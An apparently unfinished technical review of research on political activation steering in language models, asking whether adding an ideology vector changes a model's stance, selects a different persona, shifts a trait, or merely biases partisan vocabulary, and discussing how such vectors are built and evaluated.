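# Whether Political Activation Steering Changes a Language Model's Stance or Selects a Different Persona

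## What political steering is and four ways to read its effect

Political steering makes a language model write more liberal or more conservative text by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it runs. The vector's sign determines whether the text leans left or right. Steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights (the billions of parameters set during training). The general technique is called activation steering and works on many things besides politics.

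A typical example comes from Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, for a statement about immigration and started its answer with "Regarding immigration, I believe that". Without steering, the model called for a humane approach, with a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants and some attention to border security. When they steered it in the liberal direction, it wrote about systemic injustice and the struggle for immigrant rights. When they steered it equally strongly in the conservative direction, it called for immigration laws that protect national security, admission by merit, and a policy founded on liberty rather than "socialism or globalism".

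Steering clearly changed the words, but it is less clear what changed in the model to produce them. Kim and colleagues describe the intervention in their abstract as steering outputs toward a liberal or conservative stance, and in their appendix as simulating left-leaning and right-leaning perspectives. These descriptions could mean the same thing, but they could also refer to different changes, since a person can come to hold a view or can play somebody who holds it.

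### The steering equation

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The model turns its input into those probabilities through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7b-chat. At each token position the model carries a vector of 4,096 numbers called the residual stream, and every layer takes that vector as input and adds something to it. Part of the addition comes from attention heads (32 per layer in this model), which bring in information from earlier tokens. The rest comes from a block that processes each position separately. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, either in the residual stream or at a single head. After the last layer, the model compares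 the residual stream with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a closer match makes that token more likely.

Researchers often look for political information in activations with a linear probe, a model trained to predict a label, such as party, by multiplying each number in an activation by a weight and summing the results. Kim and colleagues trained one for each of the model's 1,024 heads to predict how liberal or conservative a US lawmaker's voting record was, using the head's activations on a prompt that named the lawmaker. A probe's weights form a vector of the same length as the activation, so they define a direction in activation space. A direction along which liberal and conservative examples differ is called an ideology direction. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) instead found theirs by taking the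 difference between the average activations for conservative and liberal texts.

Steering then comes down to one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model has computed, v is the ideology direction, and α is the steering strength, a multiplier the researcher chooses. A positive α moves h along v, a negative α moves it the opposite way, and an α of zero leaves it unchanged. The later layers receive h′ in place of h and otherwise compute as usual. In the political experiments, researchers repeat this addition for every token the model generates, usually at many attention heads at once.

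The method predates its political use. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", then added the scaled difference to the model's activations while it completed other sentences. This changed its completion of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

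Values of α are hard to compare across papers. Gurgurov and colleagues give v a length of one and multiply it by σ, the standard deviation of a head's activations along v. Their main setting of α = 25 therefore shifts each chosen head by 25 standard deviations, which is a very large change. Kim and colleagues also multiply by a standard deviation, but their v is the raw vector of probe weights, which has no fixed length, so their α of 20 is in different units. It is best to report strength relative to the normal size of the activations. Usable strength is also limited. When Kim and colleagues went beyond 30 in either direction, fewer than four in ten outputs were coherent, and one model's essay on abortion turned into an endless loop about not being able to work.

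### Many authors, one Assistant

The idea that steering might change who is speaking, rather than what the speaker thinks, comes from how developers train these models. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token across a large body of text by people who disagree with each other. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that doing this well requires inferring something about the author. For example, to plausibly continue a text that begins by promising the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to infer what else a person with that belief is likely to believe.

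Andreas illustrated the point with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of propositions A, one third believed a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, even where the two contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short articles without author labels, but a linear probe could still identify the author's type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. This method is similar to steering, except that it replaces the state, while steering adds to it.

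Andreas concluded that such a network has no beliefs as a whole, because it contradicts itself from one sample to the next, and that only the authors it models have beliefs. The toy is limited because its authors consist only of their beliefs, so changing the author and changing the beliefs are the same operation. Real authors also have names, jobs, manners and tempers, so either can change without the other.

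Around the same time, janus (2022) described the distinction in terms that others adopted, in the Alignment Forum essay *Simulators*. The model is a simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra. A character can have beliefs and goals, but it is not the algorithm that produces it. janus compared using such a model as an agent to hiring an agnostic politician to endorse hardline views, who talks convincingly but could argue the opposite case just as easily.

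*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known illustration of this idea. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, eventually gives up, and has it reveal the object. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, so it had not settled on one at the start. The paper suggests that the model treats characters the same way, keeping a range of possible speakers open and narrowing it as the text goes on. It describes this as "role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no true voice underneath the characters.

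They were writing mainly about base models, which have had only pretraining. Chat models also go through post-training, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes as picking one character from the cast and putting it at centre stage. That character is the Assistant persona, the voice a chat model uses when nobody has requested another. A persona is a character with an identity and a set of attributes in whose voice the model writes. The later persona selection model builds on the same idea. A chat model can still leave the Assistant persona after post-training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the activations of several open models away from the Assistant, some of the models invented human biographies and gave themselves new names.

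Kim et al. and Gurgurov et al. both steered chat models, so it is reasonable to take the "I" in the unsteered immigration statement as the Assistant. The statement still uses "I" after the vector is added, but whether it refers to the same character is an open question.

### What a political score records

A model has a stance on a political claim if it consistently supports or opposes that claim across questions, formats and tasks. Most of the difficulty in measuring a stance is in establishing this consistency.

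The most familiar instrument is the Political Compass Test, a public online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Gurgurov and colleagues used the test to measure the effect of steering. When they intervened on 256 of the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a quarter of the total, the model's position moved in the direction they steered it for all eleven wordings of the question that they tried.

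Much smaller changes, such as rewording the question, also move a model's position on the compass. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) found that asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of each proposition, instead of asking how it "perceives" it, moved the model further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. The two models it examined most closely mostly agreed with about a third of the propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free prose. Newer models have the problem too. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee et al., 2026) tested eight more recent models under 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format, and found that language alone often shifted the result by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. It also showed that random answers produce a score in the centre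 once the order of options is balanced, so a "centrist" score may mean only that a model is too weak to respond to the content.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the test for a practical reason. Its experiments involve millions of responses, and free text on that scale would cost too much. But the test gives only a narrow view of what a model would otherwise write, and *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) adds the concern that a model may recognise a questionnaire item as a test. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method in *Whose Side Are You On?*. They showed models 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries, asked about each post in five multiple-choice formats, and also had the model write a reply and a comment, which a second model classified. They dropped the cases where the formats conflicted. This comes closer to measuring a stance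 in the sense above, though human checkers rejected some of the classifier's labels, accepting 31 of 35 for replies and 28 of 35 for comments.

The other common method is to rate essays. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o score 1,134 essays on a seven-point scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. On a sample of 21, its scores agreed closely with the average of ten human raters from across the political spectrum. But a single score can hide contradictions within an essay. Under strong conservative steering, Llama-2-7b-chat wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose regardless of gender, and in the next sentence that marriage should be between a man and a woman. Kim and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o to rate the political ideology "of the writer", which assumes that each essay has a writer with an ideology.

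All of these instruments score the model's words, so the same answer gets the same score whichever persona the model is voicing. Debevc and colleagues found that with no persona in the prompt, 71% of the economic answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B pointed left. When they told the model to answer as a right-wing libertarian, 85% pointed right. That shift is not good evidence that the role prompt converted the model to free-market economics, but a real conversion would look the same on the compass. A shift after steering could also come from a change of role, and in that case the prompt contains no instruction that would reveal it.

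### Four readings

On the stance-change reading, steering changes the position from which the current speaker reasons and answers. The conservative immigration statement still comes from the Assistant, which now favours admission by merit. This reading is true only if the model represents the speaker's position somewhere that later computation uses, and the vector changes that representation without changing the speaker's identity.

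On the speaker-selection reading, steering makes the model simulate a different speaker who already holds the other position, rather than changing the original speaker's view. For this to happen, the activations would have to encode which character is speaking, and the vector would have to shift that encoding toward a character whose politics come with a background, a manner and opinions on other subjects.

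Ideology also correlates with temperament and tone. In the trait reading, steering moves the current speaker along one of these personality or style directions, which changes its politics. The Assistant might become blunter or more respectful of tradition, for example, and its political stance would shift as a result. A trait direction is a vector for one graded characteristic, such as flattery or distance from the Assistant persona, that can change while the speaker stays the same. Work on persona vectors extracts directions of this kind. The trait reading is correct only if the ideology direction overlaps with a trait direction and that overlap causes the political shift.

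On the output-bias reading, the most deflationary of the four, steering changes the probability of partisan words without changing any position, speaker or trait. "Merit" and "security" become more likely, "equitable" becomes less likely, and the rest of the paragraph follows from those word choices. This requires the vector to affect the final token scores more or less directly, without passing through any computation about politics or the speaker. That could happen near the end of the network. If u is the stored vector for a token, adding αv to the last residual stream changes that token's score by α(u · v), ignoring a rescaling step, so the score rises for every token whose stored vector points along v.

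More than one of these readings can hold at once. An ideology direction built from real examples may be a sum of several parts, one tied to positions, another to speakers or tone, and another to vocabulary. Adding αv adds all of them in proportion, but the balance of their effects can change as α grows because later layers respond nonlinearly. One effect can also cause another, since each token the model writes becomes part of its input. If a bias puts "globalism" into the second sentence, that word is evidence about what sort of person is writing, and by the fourth sentence the model may be writing as that person.

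## How an ideology direction is built and what it separates

The meaning of an ideology direction depends on the liberal and conservative examples researchers build it from. If the two sets differ only in the position they take, the direction can only represent position. In practice, the sets usually also differ in speaker, topic and writing style, and the direction represents those differences too.

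### What a contrast puts into the vector

The simplest recipe is the difference between the two sets' average activations. Suppose each activation is a sum of separate parts: one for the position, one for the speaker, one for the topic and one for the register (the tone, formality and layout of the text). The difference between the two averages is then also a sum:

v = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + Δ₃d₃ + Δ₄d₄

Each d is the direction for one characteristic, and each Δ is the average difference between the two sets on that characteristic. A characteristic drops out of v only if its average is the same in both sets.

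Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, showed how much a steering vector can represent the topic of its examples instead of the intended concept. They built vectors for ten concepts from a general benchmark, first from examples with a natural mix of topics, then from equally large sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The second kind of vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction for that topic group, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are unrelated, so it mostly represented the topic. Its steering score was also 46% lower. Subtracting the topic part restored the score but required topic labels. Their own method recovered most of the loss without such labels by discarding directions along which examples of other concepts also vary.

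Using a linear probe instead of averages does not solve the problem, because training gives weight to anything in the activations that helps predict the label, whether it reflects a political position or a habit of speech.

### Lawmakers' names

Kim and colleagues built their direction from 552 prompts, one for each person who served in the US Congress of 2019 to 2021, plus the president. Each prompt asks for a statement by a named politician and starts the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They measured voting records with DW-NOMINATE, a standard score in political science that runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They trained each head's probe with ridge regression, which fits weights to predict the score while keeping them small. They fitted the probes on half of the lawmakers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

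The rank correlation between the best head's predictions and the true scores was 0.854 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.846 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.861 in Vicuna-7b. Many heads in the middle layers did almost as well. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so the probes were not just fitting noise. Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones (0.855 against 0.854 in Llama), which supports the idea that this information lies along a straight line in activation space.

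Much of that correlation comes from party, though. The real Congress is close to an even split between two parties whose scores do not overlap. If it were exactly that, a predictor that separated the parties perfectly but ranked the members of each party at random would still reach a rank correlation of 0.75. A correlation of only about 0.4 within each party would raise the total to 0.85. The same pattern appears when a model compares politicians explicitly. Wu, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, had ChatGPT compare senators in pairs and turned the answers into a scale. The scale correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, but at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. So the lawmaker direction probably contains both a party label and a weaker ordering by ideology within each party.

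Each prompt names a politician but doesn't state a political position. The probe reads the activations just before the model begins to write as that politician, so any information about the politician's positions has to come from what the model associates with the name. But the model also associates the name with a home state, a religion, an age and a way of talking, and Republicans and Democrats in Congress differ on average in most of these. The labels come from votes, which are a good measure of position, but using them doesn't remove the other differences from the activations. Steering along a lawmaker direction could therefore plausibly change which speaker the model imitates rather than the model's own stance.

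Kim and colleagues also tested whether the probes had merely picked up memorised scores. They prompted the models for statements by 400 US news outlets and applied the lawmaker probes without retraining them. Averaged over the 32 best heads, the predictions correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.798 in Llama, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. This is good evidence that the direction applies beyond members of Congress. But the "reported that" prompts still named a source with a recognisable voice, so the test does not show whether the direction represents a political position or a type of speaker.

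The direction is also fairly specific to US politics. For 411 political parties outside the US, the correlation in Llama was only 0.531. It was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but negative in some other countries. A direction that captured general left–right position would have transferred more evenly, although the model may just know less about parties in some of these countries.

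The best hint that the probe tracks more than who is speaking comes from essays that Mistral wrote with no steering and no named politician. Kim and colleagues applied the lawmaker probe at each token. Its prediction was liberal while the model wrote that immigration "can bring many benefits" and conservative a few sentences later, when the model described the problems that opponents see. The Assistant was writing throughout, so the prediction followed the argument. However, these examples were hand-picked. Both passages also report what some group of people argues, so the probe might still be tracking whose view the model is describing.

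### Tweets by members of Congress

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023, each labelled with its author's party. Tam ran every tweet through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and trained a probe at each layer to predict the party.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was close to 0.5 in the first few layers and had passed 0.92 by layer 14. Tam chose layer 18 for steering because the direction was stable by then and enough layers remained to process the change. The probe's AUC there was 0.945, and 0.935 on held-out tweets. The plain difference between the Republican and Democratic averages had an AUC of only 0.715.

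Tam takes this gap as a sign that the model represents partisanship along several dimensions. The gap could also arise because tweets vary a lot in topic. A probe can help cancel that variation by giving weight to directions that carry no partisan information, but a difference of averages cannot. Under either explanation, the direction that best predicts party may not be the one the model uses when it generates text. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it answered correctly 64.4% of the time, which means that much of the information the probe finds is missing from the model's answers.

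To look inside the direction, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In this case the dictionary had 32,768 entries, called features, and each activation could use 64 of them. Tam then read the thirty tweets that activated each of the most predictive features most strongly. Five of the top ten had recognisable political content:

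- attacks on the Biden administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy (all 30 tweets Republican)
- voting rights and the defence of democracy (all 30 Democratic)
- Republican opposition messaging (all 30 Republican)
- crime and inflation (29 of 30 Republican)
- social justice advocacy on abortion and guns (28 of 30 Democratic)

The others were harder to interpret. One of them fired on angry rhetoric from both parties, in a 16 to 14 split.

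These features look like talking points, which combine a position with a choice of subject and wording. Inflation, for example, was a Republican topic in those years, but people can complain about it without taking a position on how to address it. Tam used tweets partly because voting scores contain no information about how partisans talk. That is sensible for studying partisan language, but it deliberately makes register part of the contrast.

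Tam's follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), gives a rough idea of how much register the partisan direction contains. Tam pushed activations six units along individual features and measured how far each push moved them along that direction. Positive numbers mean a move toward the Republican side.

| Feature | Tam's classification | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Biden rhetoric | policy | +1.46 |
| Progressive advocacy | policy | −1.28 |
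| Energy, taxes and spending | register | +1.29 |
| Institutional voice | register | −1.16 |
| Formal discourse | register | +0.44 |

Two of the three register features lie about as far along the partisan direction as the two policy features do. Tam classified the features, and the one about energy, taxes and spending arguably belongs with policy. The formal discourse feature is a clearer case. It fires on tweets with numbered items, lettered sub-points and cited statistics, on subjects from Chinese military spending to civil rights, and 18 of the 20 tweets in its party count were Republican. Llama's Instruct version tends to answer in that format, which the direction scores as slightly Republican. On 83 of 84 test prompts, this feature contributed more than any other to the model's partisan score, which was slightly Republican on average even though the answers were balanced. The contribution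 was small, about 0.03 out of an average score of 0.169, and most of the rest was a constant inherited from the tweets.

Tam accepts that the direction is whatever separates the two parties' tweets, and argues that it captures something real because it strongly affects the model's writing. That is probably true, but adding a mixture of position, topic and register would also change the writing, so the effect cannot show which of the three is responsible.

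### Opposed statements

An ideology direction can be built without named speakers, by contrasting statements that disagree. Gurgurov and colleagues' difference of averages does this. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, turned statements from the Political Compass Test into pairs of opposing prompts, either by rewriting them or by using templates for agreeing and disagreeing. They then trained a probe to tell the two sides apart at each of five layers, with separate vectors for the economic and social axes. In one version they combined the five vectors into a weighted average, giving more weight to the layers where the probe separated the sides better.

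The way Nadeem and colleagues selected contrasting pairs may reintroduce differences in topic. They kept only pairs whose sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning) had a cosine similarity below 0.15. But embeddings usually place sentences about the same subject close together, even when they take opposite positions, such as "taxes on the rich should rise" and "taxes on the rich should fall". The filter is therefore likely to reject pairs that differ only in position and keep pairs that also differ in subject. Nadeem and colleagues also scored the model's bias by counting words such as "equality" and "heritage" in its output, so a vector that only made those words more likely would have counted as a success.

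The vectors also depend on the language of the statements, so *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), which extends this method to more languages, maps the vector from each language into a shared space before steering.

"Left" and "right" each combine several positions. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, split them into four contrasts: equality against markets, internationalism against nationalism, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. They had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines. This controls well for topic, because both statements respond to the same event, and both have the same author. GPT-4o may still have given its left-leaning and right-leaning statements different tones.

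Hu and colleagues used these data to build vectors in eight open models. If the four contrasts were all aspects of a single left–right axis, their left-leaning ends should point roughly the same way. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, one of their methods instead gave a correlation of 0.85 between economic equality, which is left-leaning, and civil authority, which is right-leaning. By layer 28 the correlation had fallen to −0.17. That method takes the direction along which the differences between paired statements vary most, which at an early layer could easily be something other than politics, such as sentence structure. Hu and colleagues interpret the drop as the model gradually separating concepts that its earlier layers mix together. A steering vector from an early layer can therefore represent something nearly unrelated to what a vector with the same name represents at a late layer.

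Accuracy also depended on the method. Using the same statements from Llama 3 8B, a trained probe identified the political side of new statements with 96% accuracy, the difference of averages with 92%, and the largest-variation method with 84%. In most of the smaller models, the largest-variation method was close to guessing.

Statement contrasts also have a limit that better data would not remove. The model receives the statements as input, and it can represent a text as left-wing without adopting that stance. A direction built this way clearly represents the politics of the text, but it may not represent the position of whoever writes the next sentence.

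### Agree and disagree

Of the available methods, an agree/disagree contrast comes closest to isolating stance. The researcher shows the model a political claim and compares its activations when it agrees and when it disagrees. The claim and the speaker can stay the same in both cases.

The main risk is that the vector represents the answer word or letter instead of the opinion. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on judgements of social behaviour in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. They built a vector from questions where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vector. If the vector represented the judgement, it should have favoured whichever letter now stood for "expected". Under all five reassignments, it pushed more strongly toward the old letter than toward the old meaning. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared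 length produced 96.3% of this effect. On another dataset of moral judgements, however, the vectors mostly followed the meaning.

The same could happen with politics. If "agree" is the liberal answer to most claims, the vector will contain a tendency to agree, and a model steered with it will look more liberal on any questionnaire worded the same way. A researcher can avoid this by making "agree" the conservative answer to half the claims. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which describes the same confound in a logic task, suggests balancing the examples by answer, swapping the labels, or removing the part of the vector that lines up with the model's output words.

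The two sides of a contrast can also be different characters even when the model answers only yes or no. For its politically liberal vector, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) instructs the model to answer "as someone who holds politically liberal views" and values social equity and environmental protection. The opposite instruction is to answer as someone who values limited government and traditional social structures.

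### Parties and voters

Some political directions are explicitly about other people. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, wanted to forecast elections from a model's activations. They took real parties' answers and comments from voting-advice websites, asked the model which party had given each answer, and trained a probe for each party. They then searched the model's weights for vectors aligned with each probe's direction, and kept a vector only if reversing its contribution made the party's name less likely as the next word.

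Next they gave the models descriptions of voters, including age, income, education and views on issues like immigration, then asked which party each person would vote for. They measured how strongly each description activated the party vectors. Across seven models and six national elections, estimates based on these activations were often closer to real survey data than the models' own answers.

So these vectors reflect what the model has learned about which people support which parties. Ball and colleagues say this does not mean that models hold preferences or beliefs. The prompts are in the first person ("I vote for the party"), but the "I" is an invented voter. The vectors also directly affect vocabulary. When the researchers amplified them during non-political questions, such as which ice cream flavour a person would order, the party's name became more likely. This is expected given how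 they chose the vectors, and it fits the output-bias reading.

A party direction could represent the party of the speaker, the user or somebody mentioned in the text. Tam describes the tweet direction as part of the model's picture of its user, in which case steering might lead the Assistant to cater to an imagined Republican reader. But the tweets had no user, and the probe could have used information about either the author or the text.

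### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show why this matters for steering. Suppose a model has three perpendicular directions, for stance, speaker and register, and two researchers each build an ideology direction. The first contrasts lawmakers and gets (0.3, 0.8, 0.5). The second contrasts agreement and disagreement and gets (0.8, 0.1, 0.2). Their cosine is

(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.990 × 0.831) ≈ 0.51

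Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. If the researchers compared their vectors, they would reasonably conclude that they had found related things. Now suppose they scale both vectors to length one and steer with equal strength, and that the person rating the essays responds equally to what the essay argues, who seems to be writing and how it sounds.

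| Contrast | Stance | Speaker | Register | Change in essay rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 1.62 |
| Agree/disagree | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 1.32 |

Both vectors steer the essays, but the agree/disagree vector changes stance more, even though the lawmaker vector looks like the better one. Nearly three quarters of the agree/disagree vector's effect comes from stance. For the lawmaker vector, less than a fifth comes from stance and half comes from the speaker. To get the same change in stance with the lawmaker vector, the first researcher would have to steer about 3.2 times harder, which would shift the speaker component by 2.6, compared with 0.12 for the agree/disagree vector.

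Even a higher cosine would not necessarily show that the directions represent political stance. A direction built from lawmakers and one built from news outlets could be nearly identical if both mostly represent who is speaking.

The three components are also unlikely to be perpendicular in a real model. If the training data mostly pairs certain positions with certain speakers and a certain register, the model's directions for stance, speaker and register may partly overlap. Adding one would then add some of the others, even if the contrast were perfectly balanced.

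## What models write when the ideology direction is added

If an ideology direction mixes position, speaker and register, adding it should change all three in the text. Published outputs do show all three changes, sometimes within a single sentence, so it is hard to tell which change caused the others.

### Essays on nine issues

Kim and colleagues asked three chat models for statements on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and free speech, with the same opening words as in the immigration example. They steered between 16 and 96 attention heads at a time, at seven strengths from −30 to 30. They generated one essay for each combination of model, issue, strength and number of heads, for a total of 1,134.

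GPT-4o rated essays from all three models as more conservative when the steering was more conservative. The correlation between steering strength and rating was 0.607 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.396 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.381 in Vicuna-7b. These figures cover only essays with 64 or more steered heads, where steering had more effect. The squared correlations suggest that strength explains roughly 37% of the variation in ratings for Llama and 15% for the other two. Steering therefore shifts the average rating, but in Mistral and Vicuna it is a poor predictor of any one essay's rating. It was most reliable on immigration and abortion, and less so on free speech and trust in science.

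The ratings are probably a good measure of how the essays come across to readers, because GPT-4o agreed closely with the human raters (0.91, where 1 is perfect). But people rated only Llama's essays, so nobody checked GPT-4o's ratings for the two models that responded less to steering.

However, an essay's rating can change even when the model's position doesn't. To test whether steering worked on events after Llama's training data ended, Kim and colleagues gave it a neutral summary of the ADVANCE Act, a US law that supports nuclear energy. Across 21 essays, the correlation between steering strength and rating was 0.479. But in the printed examples, the model supports the law whichever way it was steered. The liberal essay praises the law for helping marginalised communities and building a "more just and equitable" nuclear sector, while the conservative essay praises it for reducing dependence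 on Russia and China. On a 2023 strike by US car workers, where the correlation was 0.470, the model's position did change. The liberal essay called the strike "a powerful display of solidarity", and the conservative one was a single sentence calling it unnecessary.

Kim and colleagues also compared steering at different depths in Llama. The correlation was 0.540 when they steered heads in the first 21 layers but −0.022 when they steered heads in the last 11, even though some of those later heads predict lawmakers' ideology about as well as the best heads in the middle layers. Under conservative steering in the late layers, the model still wrote that everyone should have the right to marry the person they love.

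Adding the vector at late layers had an effect of about zero, which is a problem for the simplest version of the output-bias reading. If the vector raised the scores of partisan words directly, it should work well close to the output. The late layers may have needed a larger vector, because the residual stream usually grows with depth and a fixed addition then matters less. Even so, the result suggests that later layers must process the vector before it can change the text.

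Kim and colleagues supplied the words "I believe that", so the first person in these essays is not evidence of a new character. They also didn't ask the steered models who was speaking. The best hint of a new character is an essay in which Llama, steered right in the early and middle layers, rejects same-sex marriage because "it goes against my religious beliefs". The Assistant persona does not normally have a religion. But people who argue against same-sex marriage often use this phrase, so the model could have reproduced it as part of the argument without simulating a believer.

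### Completions with invented sources

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along the direction learned from tweets by members of Congress. Each added vector was 15–30% of the activation's size. Most of the 150 political prompts were unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would". Tam describes three patterns in the results.

In a stance inversion, steering left and steering right produce opposite conclusions. The output described Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective" under leftward steering and as "a nightmare for taxpayers" under rightward steering.

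In a register shift, the model reaches the same conclusion but presents it differently. For example, the model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was steered left or right. When steered left, it had a former Democratic senator call repeal "reckless", and when steered right, it listed medical associations that opposed repeal.

The third pattern is invented quotation. The "nightmare" answer credits the phrase to Mo Brooks, a real Republican congressman, and adds a made-up estimate of the tax increase. This happened at the weakest steering strength Tam used. On other prompts, the model invented statements attributed to Anthony Fauci and a Democratic senator when steered left, and to the physician Marc Siegel when steered right.

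Tam concludes that the direction encodes who says what, and for which side. But a text that quotes Mo Brooks has a narrator who is not Brooks, and that narrator may be the same in every condition, so the quotes don't show that steering makes the model speak as a partisan. A byline is better evidence because it names the writer. A byline also appeared when Tam removed the partisan direction by deleting the part of each activation that lies along it.

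| Prompt | Direction removed | Steered left | Steered right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | "a step back for patient care" | "more equitable and effective" | "a nightmare for taxpayers", citing Mo Brooks |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | "a disaster for American democracy", with a byline for Jonathan Turley | a "grave threat", citing Barack Obama | "a power grab by Trump", then an argument that a court of 13 would be constitutional |
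| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the US Senate | "a champion of the working class" | "the radical left", with a byline for Michael Barone |

In the Supreme Court row, the model steered left opposed adding seats to the court, which was mainly a Democratic proposal, and attributed that opposition to a Democrat. Steered right, it blamed Trump and then defended the idea's legality. The leftward result would be expected if the vector made Democratic names more likely without changing the position. But the names do not always match the steering direction either. The people the model quoted under rightward steering included Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist who is hardly a figure of the right.

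Tam does not report how often each pattern occurred, so it is unclear how typical these examples are. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam acknowledges that steering sometimes produced left-leaning text where right-leaning text was expected, and vice versa.

Tam also steered the model on questions that weren't explicitly political. When asked what the American Dream means today, the model described a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates about the treatment of people of colour when steered left, and an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour* about liberty when steered right. When asked where to move, it suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Tulsa when steered right.

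Steering barely changed the answers to questions about cars and home energy. Both energy answers listed electricity, natural gas and solar, in that order. The car answers named different car models, but the rightward-steered one listed electric and hybrid cars first, which is not an obvious conservative choice. This is some evidence against a wholesale change of character, since a committed partisan might well have views on gas and solar. But all of these questions used the lowest steering strength, 15%, and stronger steering might have changed the answers.

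#### Was the Assistant speaking to begin with?

Showing that steering replaced the Assistant requires knowing what the model wrote without steering. Tam's first paper gives examples of leftward steering, rightward steering and removal of the direction, but none from the unmodified model. The examples with the direction removed can't serve as a baseline, because removal is also an intervention.

*The Neutral Mask* helps fill this gap by reporting how the unsteered model responded to 84 prompts, some of which the first paper also used. The model answered "Medicare for All would" with a neutral description of a proposed reform. On abortion, it called the topic "complex and sensitive" and began listing arguments on each side. The first paper's steered outputs, by contrast, tend to favor one side within the first few words.

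Steering may not be the only cause of this difference. Chat software normally wraps a user's message in markers that show where the message ends and the Assistant's reply begins. Without them, even a chat model may continue the text as if it were part of a web page. Tam does not say whether the steering experiments used these markers, but many of the outputs look as if they were generated without them. They finish the user's sentence instead of replying to it, and they include bylines, a publication date and phrases like "5 experts weigh in". Their style is closer to that of the base model, which continued the same Medicare prompt with "be a disaster for the American people" without any steering.

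If the markers were missing, the Assistant may never have been the speaker, and the vector may have only changed which kind of web page the model was writing. If they were present, something pushed the model out of the Assistant's usual format, which would be much better evidence for speaker selection. But the same thing happened when Tam removed the direction, so moving toward one party cannot fully explain it.

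The follow-up also shows how steering with single features affected the text that the base and chat models wrote for 12 prompts. With the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model kept describing their aims. Tam's explanation is that post-training disconnected the partisan direction from the model's output without removing it.

The partisan direction can still affect the chat model's output, since adding the full direction changed it in the first paper. The single features were also a much weaker partisan push. At the same strength, the anti-Biden feature moved the activations only about an eighth as far along the partisan direction as the full direction did. But this doesn't explain why the same small push was enough for the base model. The base model may have no settled speaker, so that a small push can select one, while the chat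 model may have an Assistant persona with a firm habit of balance. However, a trained habit of listing both sides would have the same effect even if the chat model had no persona.

### Answers to a questionnaire

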